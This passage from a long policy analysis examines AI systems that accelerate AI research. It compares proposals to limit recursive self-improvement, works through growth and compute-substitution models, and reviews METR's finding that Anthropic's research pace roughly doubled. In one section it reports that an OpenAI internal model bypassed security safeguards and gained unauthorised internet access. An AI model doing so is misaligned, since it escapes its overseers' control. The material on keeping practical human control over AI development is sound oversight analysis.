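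The frontier could still advance under his rule. Suppose laboratory A has a model that scores 100 on some scale and laboratory B has one that scores 95. B is allowed to use A's model in its research, and builds one that scores 110. B now leads and has to stop using its best model, but A is allowed to use B's model to build one that scores 120. The best score has risen by 20 points without either laboratory breaking the rule.

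This is a weakness for anyone who wants to slow AI down, but not for Howard, since the rule would prevent one company from getting far ahead of the others. Slowing the whole field would require every laboratory to stop using the best model for frontier research, which would amount to an indefinite, industry-wide waiting period.

The rule also depends on a ranking of models. Fist and Khan note that companies seem to use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. A leader could keep its strongest model out of a public ranking while still using it for research. Giving everyone else access to the best model is also dangerous, because criminals could use it too. Fist and Khan cite research in which AI models designed working viral genomes. Safeguards in the released version might block requests for such designs, but they would also give the leader some control over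 what its rivals could do with the model.

### No limit on weak recursion

Dean Ball would limit much less. He wants laws around the world against strong recursion, and he thinks people must control AI development in practice as well as in name, but he would not restrict weak recursion. He sees AI that helps to build better AI as a powerful example of an old pattern. Metalworkers have long used iron tools to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for more railways.

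Ball accepts that weak recursion could make AI improve faster than ever over the next year or so, and make it more dangerous in fields such as chemistry and code-breaking. He opposes a ban because the same abilities could produce new materials and medicines. A ban could also make AI less safe, since companies use AI to monitor their agents, find security holes and study how models work.

Ball would instead require the largest companies to admit outside evaluators, disclose worrying incidents, maintain strong security and undergo audits of their safety practices. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) had recommended some similar duties, including that developers quickly tell their governments about potentially catastrophic risks from AI-accelerated research and be able to stop people and AI systems from stealing their most important software. Ball's proposal would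 restrict OpenAI, his employer, less than most of the other proposals would, although he says he speaks only for himself.

However, weak recursion can gradually turn into strong recursion. If AI does a quarter of the research under supervision, people are fairly clearly still in charge. If AI does 95% and a manager approves its summaries, the company could still call this weak recursion, even if the manager understands very little of the work.

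Ball's audits are meant to expose this kind of nominal control, but they would help only if somebody could act on the findings. thezvi doubts that risk reports and audits will have much effect without the power to act on them, because a company could follow the wording of the rules and ignore their purpose. He accuses Anthropic of writing one safety framework to satisfy California law and keeping another for its real decisions. One could strengthen Ball's proposal by borrowing from Amodei's and letting a regulator stop training or internal use when the risk is unacceptable. Weak recursion would then remain legal, but the government could restrict it at a particular company.

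### What the pauses of 2026 cost

In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. Business Standard reports that an internal model had bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. OpenAI says it used the pause for safety and security work "at a real competitive cost", which it has not quantified. It also complains that it had to make such a decision without knowing whether other laboratories were following comparable standards.

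Anthropic moved the main training run of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei says no incident prompted the decision. The company has transferred dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and plans to transfer more than 100 others. It also reports finding and fixing more than 18,000 internal security problems, though readers cannot tell from the number alone how serious the problems were or whether fixing them required delaying training.

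*Same Song, New Ticker* argues against taking the delay at face value. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and the company will decide for itself when its preparations are good enough. It had already told investors in October, before its shares began trading, that it was delaying a training run by more than a month. It also kept releasing models, with Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more in November. The blogger still believes Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

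An example involving a larger sacrifice is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic held back from February to June. According to the same post, Amodei wrote that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If so, companies will sometimes give up a commercial advantage for safety. But holding back a release does not necessarily slow research, since a company can keep using an unreleased model internally.

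The pauses are good evidence that voluntary limits can last for weeks or a few months, but weak evidence that they would last if a company could lose its place at the frontier by keeping them. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes how Anthropic abandoned an earlier commitment not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. The company had concluded that blindly following such a principle while competitors continued would not make the world safer. Amodei now says that self-regulation is not enough, because one company that refused to comply could endanger the public.

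### What the law requires

The laws that already cover some frontier models mostly require companies to assess risks and report on them. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Business Standard points out that none of the three limits how quickly models can improve themselves.

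Two bills in Congress come closer to addressing automated research because they cover models that a company uses only internally. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to explain how they review risks before using a model internally, send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would require a report when an internal model showed, unprompted, that it could materially accelerate or automate AI research. As Fist and colleagues describe these provisions, the government would learn what was happening inside laboratories, which is roughly what Ball wants. The provisions would not impose a waiting period or a capability limit.

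Stronger rules would be hard to pass in Congress. In the November elections, the Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes it would need to pass. But Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Even if every Democrat voted in favour, at least 11 Republican senators would have to join them. Wiblin suggests attaching smaller measures to bills that a president can hardly refuse to sign, such as the annual defence bill, and wants California to act in the meantime.

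Competition law restricts what rivals may coordinate, so companies might not be able to agree on limits among themselves. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* reports that Amodei has suggested limited exemptions for cooperation on safety. Capability limits like those OpenAI proposes could well need such an exemption, so even an industry agreement might depend on the government.

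### The six proposals compared

| Proposal | What it limits | Who decides | Trigger | Main weakness | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Use of a new model to develop more capable ones | The company now; an agency under the proposed law | A model that advances the frontier | The wait may be too short, and safety work is hard to separate from capability work | An agency can extend the wait, and embedded evaluators can check the work |
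| Capability limit | How capable models may become | Laboratories by agreement, or a regulator | A threshold on perplexity and other tests | Perplexity is hard to compare and misses gains from reasoning | Regulators can combine several tests |
| Moving resources | The riskiest automated research | Policymakers set thresholds and incentives | Automation likely to pose severe risks | Companies can relabel risky research as safety work | Disclosure and verification make this harder |
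| Compute cap or halt | Total compute, or any work towards superintelligence | Governments, probably by treaty | A fixed cap, a ban or an emergency | Some countries may refuse, and better methods weaken a cap | A treaty can include rivals, and an authority can lower the cap |
| Restriction on the leader | The leading laboratory's use of its best model for frontier research | Whoever ranks the models | First place in the ranking | Rivals can keep advancing the frontier | It still stops one company from running away with the lead |
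| No limit on weak recursion | Only AI that builds its successor without practical human control | Lawmakers, with outside auditors | The loss of practical human control | Control can become nominal before anyone notices | Audits can reveal this if a regulator can act on them |

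## Does AI research by AI speed itself up?

Waiting periods and bans on strong recursion matter far more if AI research by AI keeps speeding itself up than if it gives progress a one-time boost. Better AI makes research faster, but research also gets harder as the easy ideas run out. Which effect is larger depends on numbers that economists have identified with a model but nobody has measured well.

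### The growth model

The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995 to describe innovation in general. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI. The paper defines software efficiency, *A*, by how little training compute it takes to reach a given level of ability. If a new method reaches the same level with half the compute, *A* has doubled. By one measure, better methods have cut the compute needed to train a model that matches GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years, or a factor of about 2.5 each year.

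In the model, software efficiency grows at the rate:

*c* × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

Here *R* is research effort and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when more effort goes in at once, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

Now suppose AI does all the research, running on a fixed stock of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(λ − β). Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β and slows if λ is smaller. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, *r* = λ/β, which they call the returns to research. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last.

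If β is 1 and λ is 1.2, each doubling of *A* raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the one before. If λ is 0.7 instead, each takes about 1.23 times as long.

| | λ = 1.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second doubling | 5.2 months | 6 months | 7.4 months |
| Fifth doubling | 3.4 months | 6 months | 13.8 months |
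| Tenth doubling | 1.7 months | 6 months | 39 months |
| All ten doublings | 35 months | 60 months | 182 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. A laboratory would complete them in under three years with λ at 1.2 and in just over fifteen years with λ at 0.7, even though the first doubling takes the same time in both cases. The two cases would be hard to tell apart from the first year alone.

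The ratio *r* determines whether growth accelerates, but not how sharply. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, *r* is again 1.2, but each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the one before, instead of 0.87 times.

The accelerating case cannot continue forever. If each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last, infinitely many would fit into about 46 months, and software would then be infinitely efficient. No program can do useful work without computation, so λ or β must change before that. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that already uses half of what a chip can do, which research can make at most twice as efficient. Delays also limit the acceleration, because the tenth doubling in the table takes 1.7 months, while a single frontier training run can take three months or more.

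Limits on self-improvement are not very reassuring, because AI could still improve a great deal before reaching them. They do mean that acceleration may come in spurts. Suppose training has two stages that use equal amounts of compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. If AI makes that stage a hundred times as efficient, training uses 50.5% of the compute it used before, so overall efficiency has not quite doubled. Progress then stalls until AI learns to improve the other stage. Cunningham and colleagues expect such spurts, because AI probably helps most where results are easy to check.

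### Are the returns above 1?

Researchers can estimate *r* by comparing how fast efficiency and research effort grew in the past. If both triple every year, *r* is 1. If effort triples every year and efficiency grows ninefold, *r* is 2, because efficiency doubles twice as often as effort.

Nobody outside the laboratories knows well how fast efficiency or research effort is growing. Cunningham and colleagues collect the published figures. By one estimate, the efficiency of the main training run grows by a factor of 3 a year. For the whole training process, one group estimates a factor of 3.5 and another estimates 10. Research staff at frontier laboratories grew by a factor of two or three a year, and salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models. The total stock of AI chips grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year.

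One could predict either an explosion or a slowdown from these figures, depending on which published estimate of efficiency growth one chooses. In a rough calculation, if staff grow 2.5 times a year and account for a third of research effort, and chips grow 3.3 times a year and account for the rest, effort grows about threefold a year. If efficiency also grows threefold, *r* is 1.0, on the boundary between the two outcomes. If efficiency grows tenfold, *r* is 2.1. Another estimate in the collection, 2.5 times a year for the main training run at the largest scale, gives about 0.8.

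The data on inputs also have problems. Estimates of the compute behind models released since 2024 are uncertain. Company headcounts include people who do no research, and the growth of the total chip stock may differ from the growth of any one laboratory's experiments. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much inference laboratories use for research, an input that grows when agents take over the work.

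According to Cunningham and colleagues, two studies of the history of software and AI algorithms, Erdil and colleagues (2024) and Eth and Davidson (2025), found that software progress would not accelerate on its own if research effort stayed the same. This matches the record in other industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, which have needed ever more research to keep growth steady. The finding is good evidence that β is greater than zero, but it doesn't show whether *r* exceeds 1, because *r* also depends on the extra research that better AI can do.

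Estimates of *r* from past data may also be unreliable here, because staff and chips have so far grown together. In a software-only explosion, AI labour would grow rapidly while the number of chips stayed the same, and agents might spend much of their time waiting to run experiments. Research effort would then rise more slowly than *A*, by an amount that depends on how well labour can replace compute.

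### How strong is the loop now?

The simple model assumes that AI already does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues adapt it to a world in which people still do a good deal. They ask whether there is "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that progress in AI gets faster even if the numbers of people and chips stay the same. This happens if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

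- the returns to research, *r*;
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable; and
- how much more capable AI becomes when software becomes more efficient.

Each is a ratio of percentage changes. If *r* is 1.5 but the other two multiply to only 0.5, the product is 0.75 and the loop fades. So a high *r* is not enough while AI adds only modestly to research effort. Even with full automation, returns could still be too low, so Good was wrong to think that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Full automation isn't necessary either, because progress could accelerate by itself with people in every part of the work if better models made them productive enough.

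Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. They calculate that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has made it 9% more productive since coding agents appeared.

For the loop to sustain itself, research productivity would have to rise by 15% a point, which doubles it over five points (1.15⁵ ≈ 2.0). At 9% a point, it rises by only 54%. Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, cites Epoch's rule of thumb that five points also roughly double the length of the tasks models can complete. By that rule, research productivity would have to double each time task length doubles.

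The 9% is the weakest part of the calculation because it comes from reports of how much faster engineers work with AI, which people judge poorly. METR criticised Anthropic's staff survey in May partly because, in earlier research, it had found it hard to get well-calibrated answers to similar questions. If engineers overstate the benefit, the true figure is below 9%. Cunningham and colleagues say the figure has been rising lately, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

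In a guest essay for the blog Noahpinion, Naam estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong as it is now to sustain itself. Based on the figures from Cunningham and colleagues, it would have to be less than twice as strong.

Naam relies heavily on OpenAI's records of how its models perform on the company's own research tasks. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without human help only 86% of the time. Their success rate fell to 80% on tasks of roughly 15 minutes, and July's results were about the same as the average for the year so far. Benchmark scores suggest that GPT-5.6 Sol would succeed 80% of the time on four-hour tasks, which are 16 times as long. Naam admits that the tasks differ, but he takes the gap as a sign that real research is at least ten times harder than benchmarks suggest.

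These records are good evidence that AI cannot yet do research alone, but weaker evidence about how strong the loop is. Suppose a model needs a nudge every 15 minutes but does two hours' worth of a researcher's work between nudges. It fails most tests of autonomy, yet it may still double or triple what the researcher gets done. Under Cunningham and colleagues' definition, that help counts in full. This probably explains some of the gap between the two estimates, since Cunningham and colleagues start from reported productivity when people work with the models, while Naam looks at what models can do without people. The rest could easily come from different guesses about *r*, for which published figures vary by more than a factor of two.

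Both estimates put the loop below the point where it would sustain itself, and both rely on data that could be badly wrong. Naam says he could be the next forecaster to underestimate AI. He expects autonomous self-improvement to arrive eventually, but doubts it will run away without a major conceptual breakthrough.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a slower loop, in which better AI brings in more revenue to pay for the chips and data that improve AI further. They consider it obvious that this already happens inside AI companies. This loop could accelerate progress even if the software loop were too weak to do so, but someone has to build the chips and data centres first, which gives people more time to notice and respond.

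### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the report that Salvaggio cited, provides the most direct measurement of a speed-up. METR had reason to expect little, because if ideas are getting harder to find and progress depends on ever more compute, a much faster pace requires a remarkable increase in something else. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

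METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and saw the benchmark scores of unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, records of Anthropic's spending on running agents, and the company's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up the work. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information that it considered too sensitive.

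METR then used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index to compare the company's progress before and after October 2025. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Based on this, the interviews and other evidence, METR judges that the company is improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

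The estimate depends heavily on models that the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's data included three unreleased models, whose training finished between July and October. The technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5, a released Anthropic model, had put the speed-up at 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it adds newer models. The unreleased models make it much harder to argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying rate had not changed, which thezvi says one could argue from the public models alone.

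Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR offers two explanations for the 1.4, and nobody has established which is right. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals, so comparing them could mislead.

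If Anthropic is progressing 1.9 times as fast as before and 80% of the acceleration comes from AI, as METR guesses, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9. Without AI's contribution, the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, says a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up, but none of them explains why it lasted.

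Staff told METR that AI helps mainly as an assistant and that fully autonomous contributions matter less so far, though there are signs that this will change soon. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Taken literally, that doubling would satisfy the 15% condition if the two models were less than five points apart on the index. But METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. People answered with little thought, and writing code 12 times as fast doesn't make the whole company 12 times as fast.

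In July, Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, had used a more indirect method. Anthropic had reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and applied several standard economic models to the figure. All of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled how much a researcher could get done. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. AI often writes longer code than people do, so the increase in programming work may be much less than eightfold.

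METR found no sign that a shortage of new methods, compute or data would stop progress in the next 12 months. But it says it is not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. The full report was about a hundred pages long before Anthropic redacted parts of it. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

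ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defends the cuts. He says that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, and that the information is commercially sensitive. The first worry is reasonable, because if a particular way of using agents doubles the pace of research, publishing it would spread the danger that METR was there to measure. But the same secrecy protects Anthropic's business, and outsiders can't tell how many of the cuts were necessary for safety. thezvi suggests that Congress obtain the full report.

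### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic has set a threshold for this kind of acceleration. Rodriguez describes it as the point when the company's AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

In August, the company said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with a private version that METR read. The central estimate in the private version was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less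 than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, giving her own reading of the report, thinks the company has crossed it. Anthropic's own estimate was still lower in September, when the document for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi. In November, McCandlish promised a report within weeks on where the company stands.

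Part of the disagreement may be about what to count. If the threshold concerns the overall pace, the uncertainty makes 1.9 indistinguishable from 2. If it concerns only AI's contribution, Anthropic may have further to go. METR's central figures imply that the company is progressing 1.9 times as fast as before and would be progressing 1.18 times as fast without AI, so AI multiplies the pace by about 1.6. At the top of METR's confidence interval, if AI still accounts for 80% of the speedup, it multiplies the pace by slightly more than 2. Anthropic could honestly claim either to have crossed the threshold or not, which is a problem for a threshold meant to trigger precautions.

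The threshold also doesn't measure the strength of the loop. In the growth model with λ at 1.2 and β at 1, the pace of progress rises by 15% with each doubling of efficiency, so efficiency must double five times for the pace to double. If the first doubling of efficiency takes six months, a loop that is already accelerating itself would take almost two years to reach a factor of 2. A company could also reach a factor of 2 through one very good tool and never accelerate again.

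### Compute, benchmarks and the share sale

METR, which had access to Anthropic's figures, is confident that faster growth in *training* compute does not explain the company's acceleration. But a laboratory also uses compute to run agents and the experiments they launch. If the agents helped because Anthropic kept giving them more chips, AI did cause the speed-up, but the process was not sustaining itself and might have slowed down on a fixed stock of chips. METR saw the company's spending on agents over time, so it may well know a good deal about this, but the published findings do not resolve it.

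A more serious worry is that the index, like the benchmarks Salvaggio criticises, favours tasks with answers that are easy to check. The pace could have doubled on benchmarks but risen much less on messy work, such as deciding which line of research is worth a year of effort. METR gives this as one reason it might be overstating the acceleration, but also notes that the index has sometimes understated how much models improved in practical use.

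Cunningham and colleagues have a serious reply to sceptics. They argue that a loop needs only the abilities that make AI research more efficient, rather than broad ability, and that tuning training code is the kind of well-specified task on which models improve fastest. They describe a "narrow" acceleration, in which software gets more efficient at a growing rate while AI's usefulness in the rest of the economy lags behind. So even if the benchmarks are weak evidence about medicine or law, they could be fairly good evidence about the loop. How good depends on whether AI research can continue to be mostly tuning, as Clark thinks it can. If it also needs good judgement about what to try, that need will eventually limit the narrow loop.

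The timing also suited Anthropic, which invited METR in while preparing to sell shares. Investors may like to hear that a company is improving its product twice as fast as it was a year ago. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its work, although AI companies give it free access to their models. METR also concluded that the company's August report had understated the acceleration, which would be an unlikely finding from an assessor doing its host a favour. Anthropic's financial interest is a stronger reason to be suspicious of the redactions, because the company chose what to remove. If the removed evidence made the speed-up look less impressive, readers would have only METR's word that its conclusions took this into account.

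Anthropic's interests also conflict. A faster pace may please investors, but it brings the company closer to its own threshold for taking costly precautions.

### A faster pace or a loop?

If METR is right and Anthropic's pace has doubled, mostly because of AI, then AI makes a real difference to how fast AI improves. Lambert's view that the friction is already too great for extra AI labour to matter much would also be much harder to believe. But the boost could still fade.

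For example, in the growth model with λ and β both equal to 1, a laboratory whose research effort is growing steadily might adopt a tool that doubles that effort but never improves. The pace of progress doubles at once. But the laboratory now uses up ideas faster, and each new one is harder to find, so the pace then falls. By the time its software is 1.6 times as efficient as it would have been without the tool, the pace is down to 1.25 times the old one. If efficiency was growing 2.5-fold a year before the tool, reaching this point takes one year. Eventually the software is twice as efficient as it would otherwise have been, but it improves no faster than it did before the tool.

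A single boost of this sort should have mostly worn off after a year, but METR found that the pace was still about twice the old one. This suggests that something kept adding to research effort. The argument isn't conclusive, since the boost would take longer to fade with a smaller β, and benchmark scores may not follow software efficiency exactly. Still, a doubled pace is considerably better evidence of continuing feedback if it lasts a year rather than a month.

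But more effort could have come from Anthropic hiring more researchers, giving its agents more chips, or learning to make better use of models it already had. The loop that Good and Yudkowsky had in mind requires better models to make research more productive, and even that loop might be too weak to sustain itself. At 9% a point, better models do speed up research, but progress would still gradually slow if hiring and chip purchases stopped. A laboratory can therefore get a lasting speed-up from AI even while the loop is too weak to sustain itself.

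The doubled pace METR saw is consistent with the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues. The two are not fully independent, since Cunningham works at METR, which also supported the paper. But the estimate appeared on 15 September, before METR's assessment was complete, and Cunningham and colleagues already thought the return was rising. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have recently increased again. If they keep rising with each new model while Anthropic's staff and chips grow no faster than before, the rise will be hard to explain without a nearly self-sustaining loop. If the pace instead stays near twice the old one, most of what METR saw was probably a large gain from learning to use agents.

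## Is a share of compute the right thing to limit?

A limit on compute slows automated research only if extra researchers cannot make up for the missing chips. If a company has plenty of agents but too few chips for their experiments, each chip it loses considerably reduces the research it can do. The loss matters much less if the agents can work out most of the answers without running the experiments.

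### How well labour replaces compute

Economists often describe this with a formula for research effort, *R*, which combines compute for experiments, *K*, with labour, *L*:

*R* = (0.5*K*^ρ + 0.5*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ). If the elasticity is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, so a laboratory short of one can get by with more of the other. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits research.

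Take a laboratory with *K* = 1 and *L* = 1, so that *R* = 1, and give it more labour but no more chips. With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes *R* = 2 ÷ (1 + 1/*L*), which never exceeds 2. Even unlimited labour only doubles research effort. With an elasticity of 2, ρ is 0.5, and a hundredfold rise in labour gives:

*R* = (0.5 + 0.5 × √100)² = 5.5² ≈ 30

| Labour | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
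|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | no limit | no limit |

The three columns are nearly the same when labour doubles, so a laboratory could double its research staff and learn very little about what a hundredfold increase would do.

### One set of data, two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity for AI research. They collected figures on staff, wages, compute and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period. If companies responded by using a lot more compute per researcher, that suggests compute replaces labour easily.

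The companies did respond that way, and the estimated elasticity was about 2.6. At that value, a company uses six times as much compute per researcher when researchers become twice as expensive relative to compute. In the formula above, a hundredfold rise in labour would multiply research effort by about 35.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced *K* with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, because testing an idea may require an experiment close to the size of a frontier model, and frontier models keep growing. That number depends on research compute divided by training compute, so if both grow fivefold, the company can run no more of these experiments than before. This change lowered the estimate to −0.1, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An estimate of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

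The estimates conflict because the price of each operation fell while the price of an experiment rose. Frontier training runs grew so much that an experiment near that size became more expensive, even relative to wages. Meanwhile, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. Measured against the falling price of an operation, that growing share suggests that compute is a good substitute for researchers' labor, but measured against the rising price of an experiment, it suggests that labor is a poor substitute for compute.

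The data are too weak to show which assumption is right. Many of the wages are estimates from job advertisements and similar sources. More seriously, Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant, although that number is what they wanted to study. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90% of research and development compute and final training runs only 10%. Using the wrong ratio would do no harm if the true ratio stayed the same, but nobody knows whether it did.

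If the elasticity is above 1, software could improve itself at an accelerating rate on a fixed stock of chips, as long as the returns to research exceed 1. If it is exactly 1 and the two inputs count equally, the returns would have to exceed 2, near the top of the published range. If it is below 1, research effort can grow only up to a limit. Acceleration would then require new ideas to get *easier* to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

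Newer work has not settled the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI takes over research tasks but leaves the role of experimental compute to later research. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes an argument from Epoch AI that inputs are often complements in other parts of the economy, so we should expect some complementarity in AI research too. That is a reasonable starting point when nothing better is available, but researchers and chips may not behave much like workers and machines in a factory.

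An experiment could do better, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper version would use AI labour in place of human labour. It would be cheaper still to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But going by the figures in the table, managers would have to distinguish a 33% gain from a 46% gain, which few people could do reliably. The experiment with AI labour is more promising because a laboratory can run a hundred times as many agents for a week, which it cannot do with staff.

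### Do better methods need bigger models?

Research may also need compute because some methods help only in large models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) set out to explain an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They removed innovations from a small model, separately and together, and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform as well. Together, all the innovations they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten.

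The savings were greater in larger models. Most came from the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text in sequence, to transformers, which can compare all parts of a passage at once. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly poor score, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate this trend to the compute that notable models used in 2023, and estimate that the switch cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data cut it by another factor of 3.7, and this gain also depended on scale. If each doubling counts equally, the two changes make up 88% of the progress the team could reconstruct.

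This suggests that better methods might stop helping if compute stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which a model's capability is its training compute, *T*, multiplied by the smaller of *T* and its software efficiency, *A*. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* further, to 1,000, has no effect until the laboratory gets more compute.

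Published growth rates of software efficiency are hard to interpret, since some of what looks like better research may be the effect of bigger budgets. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the efficiency of one series of modern models improves by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary transformers.

But the study covers methods only up to 2023, before most of the progress in reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning. The reconstruction accounts for a factor of 3,360, leaving a factor of about 6.5 unexplained. Better tuning might also have helped the LSTMs. And the fact that gains grew with scale does not mean that laboratories must keep growing to make new ones. A company limited to the chips it has today could still discover a method that works especially well at its present size.

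The largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the figure for 2023 relies on a very long extrapolation. If the extrapolation is sound, agents could use the same approach to find out, with little compute, which methods will improve large models, and experiments would be less of a bottleneck. If it is unsound, the 88% is unreliable. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, and that more research might improve this. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a method could make small models worse but large ones better, so a laboratory that tested it only on small models might reject it.

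### What a cap would do to research

Suppose a laboratory has experiment compute *K* = 1 and labour *L* = 100, because agents now supply most of the labour, and a cap halves its compute for experiments. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, research effort falls by about half, from 1.98 to 1.00. With an elasticity of 2, it falls by 5%, from 30.3 to 28.7. The cap therefore slows research least where agents can easily make up for missing chips, which is also where a runaway loop is most plausible.

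However, agents run on chips too. A cap that halved all the laboratory's compute would halve both the experiments and the agents, so research effort would at first fall by about half whatever the elasticity. If better software then made the agents twice as efficient, the laboratory could run as many as before. Research effort would recover to 95% of its old level if the elasticity were 2, but if it were 0.5, effort would stay at about half however good the software became.

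The laboratory keeps all its chips under the majority rule, so research slows only if people use their share of the compute less well than agents would. How much power the rule gives people again depends on the elasticity. If agents can do little without experiments, whoever directs most of the experiments largely determines what the agents achieve, but if a few small experiments are enough, people could direct most of the compute and still have little influence over the research.

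### A share of a growing total

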